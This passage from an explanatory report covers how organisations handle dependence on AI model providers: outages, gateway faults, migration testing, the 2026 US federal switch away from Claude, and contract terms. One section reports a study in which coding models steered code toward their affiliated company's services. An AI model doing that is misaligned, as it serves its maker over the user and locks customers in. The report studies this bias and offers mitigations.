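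The joint outage of September 3, 2026, is harder to interpret. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, all had trouble that morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the operators' separate explanations. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43am Pacific time, more than an hour after Claude's problems started. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

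Grok's and Claude's outages could plausibly be linked, because the two services share a supplier of computing capacity. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first Memphis data centre. Anthropic had not said whether its problems were related to Grok's when Engadget published *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The cause OpenAI gave offers little support for that theory, though its status page later recorded a second period of errors.

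The overlap mattered to anyone relying on one chatbot to back up another, even without a common cause. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status notice for staff and students, listed problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's services at the same time. Gateways may have been less affected. Claude's interface for other companies' software had problems, but OpenAI's notices named ChatGPT and Codex, so requests sent directly to OpenAI's models may have succeeded. An older Claude model might also have worked, since the status notice preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) named only Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

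The users' theory does describe a real risk for the next outage. If thousands of companies have the same second choice, they will all turn to it within minutes, and its provider may limit new traffic. A customer that needs its backup model during a large outage should check that model's rate limits in advance and, if the workflow justifies the cost, pay for reserved capacity.

Agreements between suppliers can make a model and its backup depend on the same company. When Musk's company, SpaceXAI, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) called this condition a new supply-chain risk in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. An organisation that uses Grok to back up Claude therefore depends partly on SpaceXAI for both.

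Spreading a model over several regions of one cloud also leaves it exposed to a shared cause of failure. On July 23, 2026, routine maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers spread to devices it should not have touched and cut off traffic to a region. After the first repair, the provider's automatic defence against flood attacks began dropping legitimate traffic in other regions. The disruption lasted almost seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

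### How gateways themselves fail

Every request passes through the gateway, so its downtime adds to the total. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time adds as much downtime as the shared cause above, and at 0.5% it cancels the benefit of the second provider. To limit this, an organisation can run several copies of the gateway in different places and give its most important applications a direct route to one model.

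Some gateway faults appear only when a provider is already failing. The LiteLLM gateway can limit how many requests each API key has in progress at once. Pandey and Singh report a bug in which requests that ended in a provider error were still counted as in progress. As errors accumulated, the count reached the limit, and the gateway rejected every new request for that key although none was running. Giving each entry in the count an expiry time prevents this.

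The gateway is also an attractive target because it typically holds the keys to every provider and handles every prompt and answer. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) warns that a malicious or misconfigured gateway can swap in a cheaper model, alter answers or invent usage while its responses look normal. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) discusses the danger that attackers may try to exhaust the gateway's memory by flooding it with prompts. Customers can limit the damage by capping spending on each key, restricting who may change the routes and comparing the gateway's usage records with the providers' bills.

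Fallbacks can hide errors from the people who should fix them. If the first model fails for a month and a substitute answers every request, users may notice only that the output has become worse. An alert on the share of requests that reach the substitute would catch the problem. Checking for unanswered requests would miss it, because the substitute answers them all.

Pandey and Singh found a more serious hidden error in their own prototype. With five conversations at a time, the gateway passed histories to the second model almost perfectly. With 100, only about 28% of failovers preserved the right context, because the conversations shared one store and overwrote each other. The second model received fragments of other people's conversations, yet the gateway marked every request as successful. At an insurer, the same fault could put one claimant's medical details into another's letter. Keeping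 a separate copy of each history fixed the problem, but a test with only a handful of users would not have revealed it.

An untested chain can also fail because the provider has retired the second model, the key has expired, or the account allows only a tenth of the normal traffic. Sending one or two percent of ordinary requests to each fallback reveals most of these problems within a day. Deliberately blocking the first model at a quiet hour a few times a year shows whether the substitute can handle all the traffic.

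A customer that splits its work between providers can also lose volume discounts. For example, it might get 10% off for buying $1 million of usage a year at list prices. If it moves a fifth of that to a rival and drops below the threshold, it loses $80,000 in discounts on the remaining $800,000, and another $20,000 on the part it moved unless the rival offers a similar deal. It can keep most of the saving by sending only a few percent of its usage to the backup provider and negotiating a threshold slightly below its expected usage.

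### Coding models that favour their maker's services

A gateway lets an organisation replace the model, but the application around it may still depend on the original model's provider for storage, logins and databases. Coding models can add to this dependence when they choose their own provider's services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with VIBench, a benchmark of 20 programming tasks. Several companies offer comparable services for each task, such as storing files or sending messages between programs.

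Researchers tested ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, which all sell services that code can use. For each model, they calculated how often its code used the affiliated company's services, then subtracted the average rate for three models without such ties, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. This adjusts for popular services, which any model might pick often.

Six of the ten models favoured their affiliated company by a statistically significant margin when they wrote code in a single answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest margin, at 18.8 percentage points. The margin was usually larger when models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Early choices also persisted. When that model used a Google service in the first file, Google services made up 90.3% of its choices in later files whose tasks didn't require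 them.

Some persistence is reasonable, since one supplier can be simpler to manage than four. But four of the five affiliated models that allowed the comparison persisted more, by 30 to 47 points, than unaffiliated models that had started with the same company's services. The study can't show why the models behave this way, and the competing services aren't identical. It also tested no Anthropic models and did not measure what the choices cost anyone later. It is good evidence of a bias in these models, but weaker evidence that companies end up locked in.

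Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias. Choosing a service in advance may work better. When Catal and colleagues supplied a first file that used a particular company's service, or named the company in the prompt, later files largely followed that choice. A team can therefore specify its storage, database and login services before an agent writes any code, and check new code for services it didn't ask for. Otherwise, if the provider closes the team's account, the application may be unable to reach its data even if the gateway switches models within seconds.

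## Testing whether a substitute model can do the work

A gateway counts a request as successful when a model returns an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Tursio, whose software lets employees question business databases in plain English, ran into this problem when OpenAI retired GPT-4-32k, the model behind its product. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that the company's prompts had passed all its tests on that model, but passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Both new models sometimes named database columns that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 failed to sort results by date when a user asked about the last three months, and GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that the rest of the software couldn't read.

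Tursio's product makes 33 model calls to answer an average question, so even rare errors add up. If each call independently went wrong once in a thousand times, about 3% of questions would involve at least one error.

An organisation can find such errors before customers do by running both models on the same real cases and comparing the results one by one. It has to do this, or at least save the old model's answers, before the old model is shut down. Most developers in Kim's sample of public projects changed models only after the shutdown, when they could no longer run the old model for comparison.

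### Collecting cases with accepted answers

Suppose the Munich insurer wants to know whether a Mistral model could replace Claude Opus 4.5 for writing its claims letters. It collects 700 past claims with letters that a handler approved. It uses 200 to adapt the prompts and keeps the other 500 for the final comparison, because a prompt tuned on a set of cases will do better on those cases than on new ones.

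A random sample reflects everyday work but contains few of the rare cases that do the most damage. The insurer therefore adds some, such as very long files and claims that led to complaints, and reports their results separately so they don't distort the average. Tursio drew 110 questions from its customers' past use and sorted them by difficulty. The hard ones left something unstated, such as a filter the model had to infer.

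Two good letters about the same claim can differ in every sentence, so the insurer needs written criteria for an acceptable one. It must state the right amount, cite the right policy clause and promise nothing the policy doesn't support. Even with criteria, people disagree. When three assessors at Verint, an American maker of customer-service software, graded answers about welfare benefits and banking, one misread a source text and marked a wrong answer correct. The team had to agree on rules as it went along, for instance that an answer is wrong if it omits an item from a requested list.

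Past claims also contain customers' personal data, so the insurer needs the same data-protection approval to send them to a new provider for a test as for live use.

### Checking the automatic marker

Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has more than a dozen products that use language models, and that each faces a migration about once a year. Marking every test by hand would cost too much, so Verint compared another model's marks with human judgments on 146 answers, then used that model to mark the tests.

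On Verint's own customer-service questions, a correctness score from the widely used RAGAS toolkit passed 10 of the 14 answers that people had judged wrong. Verint then gave its grading model the full source text as well as the expected answer. With both, the model passed 5 of the 14 wrong answers and 37 of the 40 right ones.

An imperfect marker makes two models look more alike than they are. Casey and colleagues estimated that their marker passes about 90% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones on these questions. At those rates, a fall of 10 percentage points in accuracy would lower the pass rate by only about 5 points. They corrected for this by repeatedly drawing plausible error rates for the marker, recalculating the difference between the models each time, and reporting the range that contained 90% of the results. The correction assumes that the marker is equally accurate for every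 model, which might not hold if, for example, it is more likely to pass answers written in its own style.

Eleven models had passed Verint's checks on privacy, licensing, cost and bias. Casey and colleagues describe how the company narrowed them down.

| Candidate | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Rejected | Did not reliably produce the output format the product needs |
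| Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 27B | Rejected | No clear improvement in correctness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rejected | Slower than the old model |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Passed, not chosen | Most correct, but expensive and missing from three of the four non-US regions listed |
| Nova Pro, Qwen3-235B | Passed, not chosen | Each missing from at least two of those regions |
| Nova 2 Lite | Chosen for work with files | Good quality; can process files |
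| Qwen3-32B | Chosen as main substitute | Good quality, low price, available in all four regions |

Qwen3-32B answered an estimated 9.8 percentage points more of Verint's own questions correctly than the outgoing model did, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2. Verint required new models to be clearly better, which is a stricter standard than a substitute needs to meet. With such small test sets, this rule may have excluded models that were just as good as the old one. Verint tested only in English, although the product works in several languages. The insurer in Munich should test substitutes on German-language claims.

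### Adapting the prompts

A prompt written for one model may work poorly with another. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with programming tasks. GPT-4o solved 91.1% of the short exercises in HumanEval. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, solved 68.7% with the prompt written for GPT-4o and 79.9% after the researchers' system rewrote it, which closed half the gap between the two models.

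PromptBridge first searches for the best prompts for the old and new models on a set of practice tasks. A third model, GPT-5, then compares each pair of prompts and describes how they differ. It applies that description to prompts for other tasks, so nobody has to optimise each one separately.

When the substitute is stronger than the old model, reusing the old prompt tends to keep it from performing as well as it could. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5.5%, while OpenAI's o3 solved 48.6% with GPT-4o's prompt and 56.4% with a rewritten one. Wang and colleagues also report that rewriting improved o3's results by 27% on SWE-Bench and 39% on Terminal-Bench, two tests of longer computer work. These gains are relative to the scores with the reused prompt, so they are much smaller in percentage points. In a system of four cooperating agents, rewriting sometimes lowered scores. When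 Llama took over only the planning, the system solved 92.1% of the exercises with the old prompt and 87.2% with the new one.

Other results give less reason to rewrite every prompt. Verint tried manual and automatic rewriting for Nova 2 Lite and found no clear overall gain. With two of the automatically tuned prompts, the model declined about 7% of the questions in the company's own set, up from 2.1%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 trials in which a prompt tuned for one model was used unchanged on another. Accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one of 11 models lowered the others' accuracy by an average of 1.4%. A prompt tuned very closely to one model is probably a worse starting point for a substitute than a plain prompt.

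When a prompt is moved to a substitute model, formatting causes more trouble than the task instructions do. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* found that task instructions carried over reliably, while output formats and provider-specific formatting needed adapting. Verint also found that Qwen3-32B struggled with the required format at first, and fixed this by adding a few correctly formatted examples to the prompt.

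The insurer can therefore start with its old prompts and rewrite those that fail. At Tursio, for example, engineers run the 110 questions on the new model, revise the prompts behind any failures using the provider's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the product's ordinary tests and, if any fail, add more questions to the set. The revised prompts passed 100% of the tests on GPT-4.1, though some had grown from a few lines to a page. Since Tursio revised the prompts until they passed, that figure doesn't show how well they would work on new questions.

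### Comparing the models case by case

The insurer now runs both models on the 500 cases it set aside. Suppose 40 letters that were acceptable from the old model are unacceptable from the new one, and 40 others go from unacceptable to acceptable. Accuracy is unchanged, but 80 outcomes (16%) are different, and 40 letters (8%) are worse. If most of the worse letters concern water damage, the insurer has a serious problem that doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

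Now suppose 45 letters break and only 25 improve, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the difference. It ignores the 430 cases where both models did equally well or badly. If the models were equally good overall, each of the remaining 70 cases would be as likely to break as to improve, like the toss of a coin. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

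(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 400 / 70 = 5.7

A value this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the fall is probably real. Using the same cases for both models makes the test more sensitive. If the old model had scored 86% on one set of 500 cases and the new one 82% on a different set, the p-value would have been about 0.09.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the substitute is good enough. The table shows the range of true changes compatible with each result.

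| Cases | Break | Improve | Change in accuracy | 95% range, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 40 | 0 | −3.5 to +3.5 |
| 500 | 45 | 25 | −4 | −7.3 to −0.7 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 | −4 | −11.3 to +3.3 |

With 100 cases, the insurer couldn't tell a 4-point fall from chance. Even if it measured no change across 500 cases, the substitute could be up to 3.5 points worse. If the insurer can accept a fall of at most 2 points, it would need about 1,500 cases to rule out a larger one at this rate of change.

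Real upgrades produce this mixture of gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a result as reliably worse if the success rate on a question fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be chance. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, results were reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points on average but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. These rates may be higher than most businesses would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

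That inconsistency matters for the insurer, which ran each case only once. When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, 175 questions went from right to wrong, but only 87 of them were reliable regressions. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 regressions that the 50 runs had revealed. McNemar's test still works for the overall change, but the insurer shouldn't treat its 45 broken letters as 45 confirmed faults. It can run those cases, and any others where a mistake would be especially serious, ten times on each model. Running the old model twice on all 500 cases would also show how many outcomes change when the model stays the same.

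Strict marking can make a formatting change look like a loss of ability. Xu and Wu found that the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when they allowed small differences in format. The strict figure is relevant if a program reads the output, but the looser one may be fairer if a claims handler reads it.

The comparison should also record cost and speed. On the same instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5. Providers usually charge by the token, a word fragment, so a substitute that uses more tokens can raise the bill even if its list price is the same.

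### Running both models and switching in stages

Past cases can't cover everything customers will ask, so the insurer next runs both models on live claims. Handlers see only the old model's letters, and the insurer stores the new model's for comparison. It pays for both models during this period. If the models can take actions such as issuing payments, the insurer must disable that ability in the new one, or customers could receive their money twice.

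The insurer can then decide what error rate would make it switch back, and move real work to the substitute in steps, for instance 1%, 10% and 50% of claims. It should assign whole claims rather than single requests, so that one customer doesn't get letters from both models. At the 1% step, it will notice only gross failures. If it sends 5,000 letters a day, the substitute will write 50 of them, and a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2% would add one bad letter every two days, which is hard to tell from chance within a week.

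The insurer won't have time for any of this if access is suspended suddenly, so it has to test its substitute in advance. It also has to repeat the test on a schedule, because prompts change, providers update their models and new kinds of claim arrive. It might rerun the 500 cases every quarter and after any change to either model. Once a year, staff could carry out and time the whole switch, including approvals, to see which steps could be faster. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, but with a test set and a fixed procedure, the company now needs a couple of weeks.

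### The US federal change of models in 2026

On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Agencies then had to replace a working model at short notice, and the State Department and the Pentagon had different problems doing so.

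The State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until March 6, one week after the directive, to move them to another approved model. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the switch moved the end date of the chatbot's data from June 2025 back to May 2024. That earlier date excludes the result of the November 2024 US presidential election, so the chatbot can't reliably say who won unless the application supplies the information.

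A test set made of older cases would miss this fault, so the set needs some questions about recent events. If the substitute fails them, the organisation can connect it to a search tool or add current documents to the prompt. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4.1, the model the State Department chose, in January 2027. If the department's chatbot still uses that model then, it will need a second migration less than a year after the first.

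The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. On March 6 its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was September 2. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, said that swapping models was simple. The slow parts were getting security approval for the new model and rebuilding the connections to other software. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

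In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and Grok did not join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal until August 31, two days before the deadline (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. The report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence.

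Kahn also warned that analysts who have learned over months which of Claude's answers need a second look may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes when the replacement makes different ones. Managers can help by giving staff a list of the substitute's new errors, taken from the case-by-case comparison, before the switch.

Courts have since blocked the government-wide ban but left the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude in place. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it proper notice, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Her final order permanently blocks the measures Anthropic challenged, but the Pentagon can still choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can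 stop buying Claude* (2026).

Anthropic lost a separate case about a different legal power. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, before the court had decided, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

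Civilian agencies are buying Claude again. On October 27 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, agreed to a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum spending. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. An agency that switched to another model in March and kept its test cases can now run them on both models before deciding whether to switch back.

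## Negotiating notice, continuity and exit terms

Tursio can now move to a new model in a couple of weeks, while the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. A contract can require the provider to keep the old model running for some of that time. Many customers accept the provider's standard agreement without negotiating, and the provider can usually change that agreement on its own.

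A customer has to negotiate with whoever sells it the model. The Munich insurer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, so it would negotiate with Amazon. Amazon can't promise to keep a model running after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

### Standard terms and what a large buyer can get

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025. The last column gives OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies, which the General Services Administration (GSA) approved in April 2026, to show what a very large buyer obtained.

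| Event | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider leaves although the customer broke no rule | 30 days' notice, at any time | At renewal, with 30 days' notice | At the end of the agreed term |
| Provider makes a major change to the terms | Takes effect after 30 days | At least 30 days' notice | Both sides must sign |
| Provider cuts functionality | Customer may leave at any time | Customer may leave if it decides within 5 business days | Government must consent first |
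| Provider accuses the customer of breaking the rules | May suspend | May suspend | Must keep performing during a formal dispute |
| Law forbids the service | May stop at once | May stop at once | May stop at once |
| Provider discontinues a paid service | No refund in these terms | Generally no refund | Refund of the unused part |
| Provider sells its business | May transfer the contract | May transfer it with 30 days' notice | Needs the government's approval |

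OpenAI's standard agreement has a newer version, dated January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses from it on functionality, refunds and lost profits that match the 2025 wording.

In 2025, Amazon's standard cloud agreement also let Amazon leave on 30 days' notice. It promised 12 months' notice before Amazon discontinued a major function of a service, unless that would be burdensome. Retiring one model among dozens may not count as discontinuing a major function. Amazon could also end the agreement immediately if it lost a partner whose technology it relied on, and it relies on Anthropic to provide the insurer with Claude.

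### Retirement and changes to the rules

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms promise that any particular model will stay available, and the retirement policies that providers publish are separate from those terms. A large buyer can ask for a contract that names the dated version of the model, sets a date before which the seller can't retire it, and guarantees a period when the old and new models are both available.

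Even the US government has asked for little protection when a model is replaced. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause published in March, would have required sellers to make a "reasonable effort" to provide the successor for 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before a minor one. If the insurer needs three weeks to test and approve a model, 30 days leaves it nine days to fix any problems it finds.

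Providers resist promising to keep a model available for longer because an old model occupies chips that could serve a newer one. A single customer with a two-year guarantee could force a provider to maintain a model that no other customer uses. A buyer may have more success by offering to pay for the extra months, or by accepting the public retirement date in return for early access to the successor.

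The address for notices is easy to negotiate. The contract can name a shared mailbox that several people read, so that a warning doesn't reach only the contractor who set up the account.

Both standard agreements give customers about a month's notice of new rules. OpenAI gives less notice of price increases, which can take effect 14 days after it posts them. But OpenAI exempts orders signed by both sides from later changes to its terms, except changes needed to comply with the law. Customers who order through an automated web page don't get this protection, so a signed order is worth having even if the customer negotiates none of its terms.

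Frozen terms cover only what the customer already uses. Under OpenAI's agreement, new terms for a service launched later apply as soon as the customer uses it. The 30-day data retention that kept banks away from Claude Fable 5 was also a condition of a new model, so a bank with frozen terms for older Claude models would still have had to accept it or do without Fable.

Providers want one set of rules for all customers, partly because they may need to respond quickly to a new kind of misuse. A reasonable compromise is to let providers change safety rules immediately but keep prices and data terms fixed until renewal.

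### Suspension and the time to fix a breach

Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's service if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, or that the law forbids the service. It may also suspend service if continuing would materially raise Anthropic's costs, or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off. It accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

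The rule about users matters most for a company that offers a model to the public. As worded, it could cause a shop to lose its whole account because one person tried to extract hacking advice from its chatbot. OpenAI is more gradual with individual accounts. It may first ask the customer to suspend the offending user, and does so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But it can also suspend the whole service over a "security emergency", which it defines broadly enough to include use that could create liability for OpenAI.

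A buyer can ask for a contract term that requires the provider to suspend only the user or API key at fault, explain why in writing, and have a named person review the decision within a day or two. Providers are more likely to accept a quick review after a suspension than a warning before it, because they don't want to wait while an attack continues.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms both give a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before the provider can end the contract. This cure period gives Anthropic's customers very little protection, because Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without alleging a breach. OpenAI cannot do this during an agreed term, so a customer with a one-year OpenAI order is better protected against losing its account, although during that year OpenAI can still retire the model the customer uses. For the cure period to be meaningful,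 a customer has to get the provider to give up its right to end the contract without a reason, or at least to give several months' notice.

### When one of the companies is sold: OpenAI and Cursor

Providers worry that a rival may buy one of their customers and use the model's answers to train its own model. A change-of-control clause lets one side cancel the contract if the other gets a new owner. An ordinary ban on transferring the contract may not cover a purchase of the company's shares, because the company that signed remains the same.

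Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several providers, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years and had a custom contract. On August 14, 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX already owned xAI, the maker of Grok, so OpenAI was now supplying a competitor.

On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract and proposed to shut off its models in Cursor on November 12. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after a change of control, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI wrote that this 76-day notice was the longest the contract provided. Cursor would keep existing models until the cutoff but get no future ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

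OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Without the change-of-control clause, OpenAI's suspicions would probably not have been enough to end the contract. Under its standard agreement, OpenAI would have needed a breach that the customer had failed to fix, or would have had to wait until the contract came up for renewal.

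Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when November 12 arrived. On December 2 the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, and adds Astra. OpenAI said the agreement also strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical work by both teams had made it possible.

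The contract secured 76 days of access to OpenAI's existing models. That gave many teams enough time to test a substitute, and the two companies time to negotiate. The contract did not secure access to new models, which a programming tool needs to compete with tools that have them. Access during the 20 days between the old deadline and the new agreement, and from then on, depended on bargaining. SpaceX could offer OpenAI a popular sales channel and technical controls on how SpaceX used the models' answers. A small software company bought by one of OpenAI's rivals would have much less to offer and should plan around the date in its contract.

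The developers who used Cursor had no say in this, but according to Constantin, they could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys, at standard prices. A business that depends on a model inside someone else's product can open its own account with the provider in advance, if the product accepts outside keys.

A customer negotiating a change-of-control clause can ask that it apply only to sales to named competitors, and that access during the notice period include new models. The customer may also want the right to end the contract if the provider is sold. Providers dislike this because a buyer would pay less for a company whose customers could all leave.

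### Transition, data and refunds

A transition clause keeps the service running at the old price for a fixed period after the contract ends. Neither company's standard terms include one, so access stops when the contract ends. A large buyer can reasonably ask for 90 days, with exceptions for non-payment, serious misuse and legal bans. Providers object mainly when they are ending the contract because they no longer trust the customer.

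The customer also needs to get its data out when the contract ends. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination, and its standard agreement sets no minimum period for downloading it first. GSA's March draft would have required an export of prompts, conversation histories, documents and knowledge bases in open formats, with enough structure to rebuild them in another system. An export clause is among the easier ones to obtain, since it requires little of the provider and reveals none of its secrets.

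Fine-tuned models are harder to keep after a contract ends, because they can't run without the provider's underlying model. GSA's draft gave the government ownership of models customised for it but left the underlying models with the provider, so an agency could own a model it had no way to run. The seller also had to delete the customised versions when the contract ended, unless the government instructed otherwise. It is more useful to demand the training examples, settings and test results, so that the customer can train a substitute.

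Payment terms can make it more expensive for a customer when a provider withdraws a model or feature. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, any unpaid part of a minimum spending commitment becomes due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. Suppose a company commits to spend $1 million in a year and has spent $400,000 when OpenAI removes a feature it needs. The agreement lets the company leave, but doesn't state whether leaving for this reason counts as "for cause". If it doesn't, the company owes the remaining $600,000 for a service it can't use. The federal version of the agreement omits the sentence that makes the unpaid commitment due.

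Buyers also risk losing prepaid credit. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* let the company suspend or terminate a credit balance along with the account. Providers resist refunds because they reserve computing power based on customers' commitments. A buyer can respond that the provider can sell unused capacity to someone else, and ask for commitments to shrink in proportion to any time without service.

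### Escrow

In software escrow, the supplier deposits the program's source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. This can work well for a conventional program because the customer can run the code on an ordinary server.

A hosted model is a much less suitable deposit. To run it, the customer would need the weights, the serving software, the safety classifiers, and enough specialised hardware and staff. The weights are also the provider's most valuable secret, and a copy outside its control gives thieves another target. Even the US government has backed away from asking for them. GSA's June draft expressly excuses contractors from disclosing model weights or source code, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

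Software that a provider installs on the customer's machines does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow customers to use such software only with OpenAI's services and require them to delete every copy when the contract ends.

Escrow would also fail in some of the cases where a customer most needs it. The US order of June 2026 required a licence to export Fable 5 to any destination, so an escrow agent probably could not have sent the weights to Munich without one.

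Escrow makes more sense for the application around the model. If the insurer buys its letter-writing program from a small software company, it can ask the company to deposit the program's code, prompts and settings in escrow. If the company fails, the insurer can run the program with its own key to a hosted model. A small supplier has more reason to agree than OpenAI does, because customers may doubt that the supplier will survive.

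### Government orders and the limits of damages

A notice clause binds the provider, but not the government. If the government orders a provider to stop serving a customer immediately, a promise of 90 days' notice doesn't make continued service lawful, and a court is unlikely to enforce the promise. The standard agreements state this exception explicitly, and even the federal terms excuse OpenAI for failures caused by "governmental action".

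Contracting with a provider's foreign subsidiary does little to protect access. Anthropic's European customers sign with its Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, but they lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

A seller's contractual promises cannot preserve or restore government agencies' access to a product when their own government bans them from using it. After the federal ban on Anthropic in February, GSA restored the company's products because a court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

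A contract can still limit the damage from an order. The provider can promise to pass on what it may lawfully disclose, to suspend no more than the order requires, to offer its other models at the same price, and to stop charging for the suspended one. An American company might also agree in advance to certify which of its users are US citizens and to give them separate keys. Such keys might have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for some Americans in June, though it would have had to trust its customers' records.

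Customers who can't negotiate a continuity commitment sometimes ask for compensation, but the standard terms allow them to claim little. The workflow in the earlier estimate would lose $720,000 in an 18-day suspension. If the company pays its provider $300,000 a year, both agreements would generally cap damages at that amount. Both also exclude lost profits, and Anthropic's excludes the cost of buying a substitute. Anthropic also accepts no liability for a suspension that its terms permit, so its customer would probably receive nothing.

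Even generous damages would come too late to help a customer through an interruption. Anthropic's terms require 45 days of informal talks before arbitration can begin, and OpenAI's require 60. Fable 5 was back after 18 days, before either period would have ended. A payment next year won't help a company answer this week's claims letters, and a small company may have closed by then. Higher damages give a provider a reason to avoid optional interruptions, but providers resist them because one fault could trigger claims from thousands of customers at once.

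### The US government's draft AI clause

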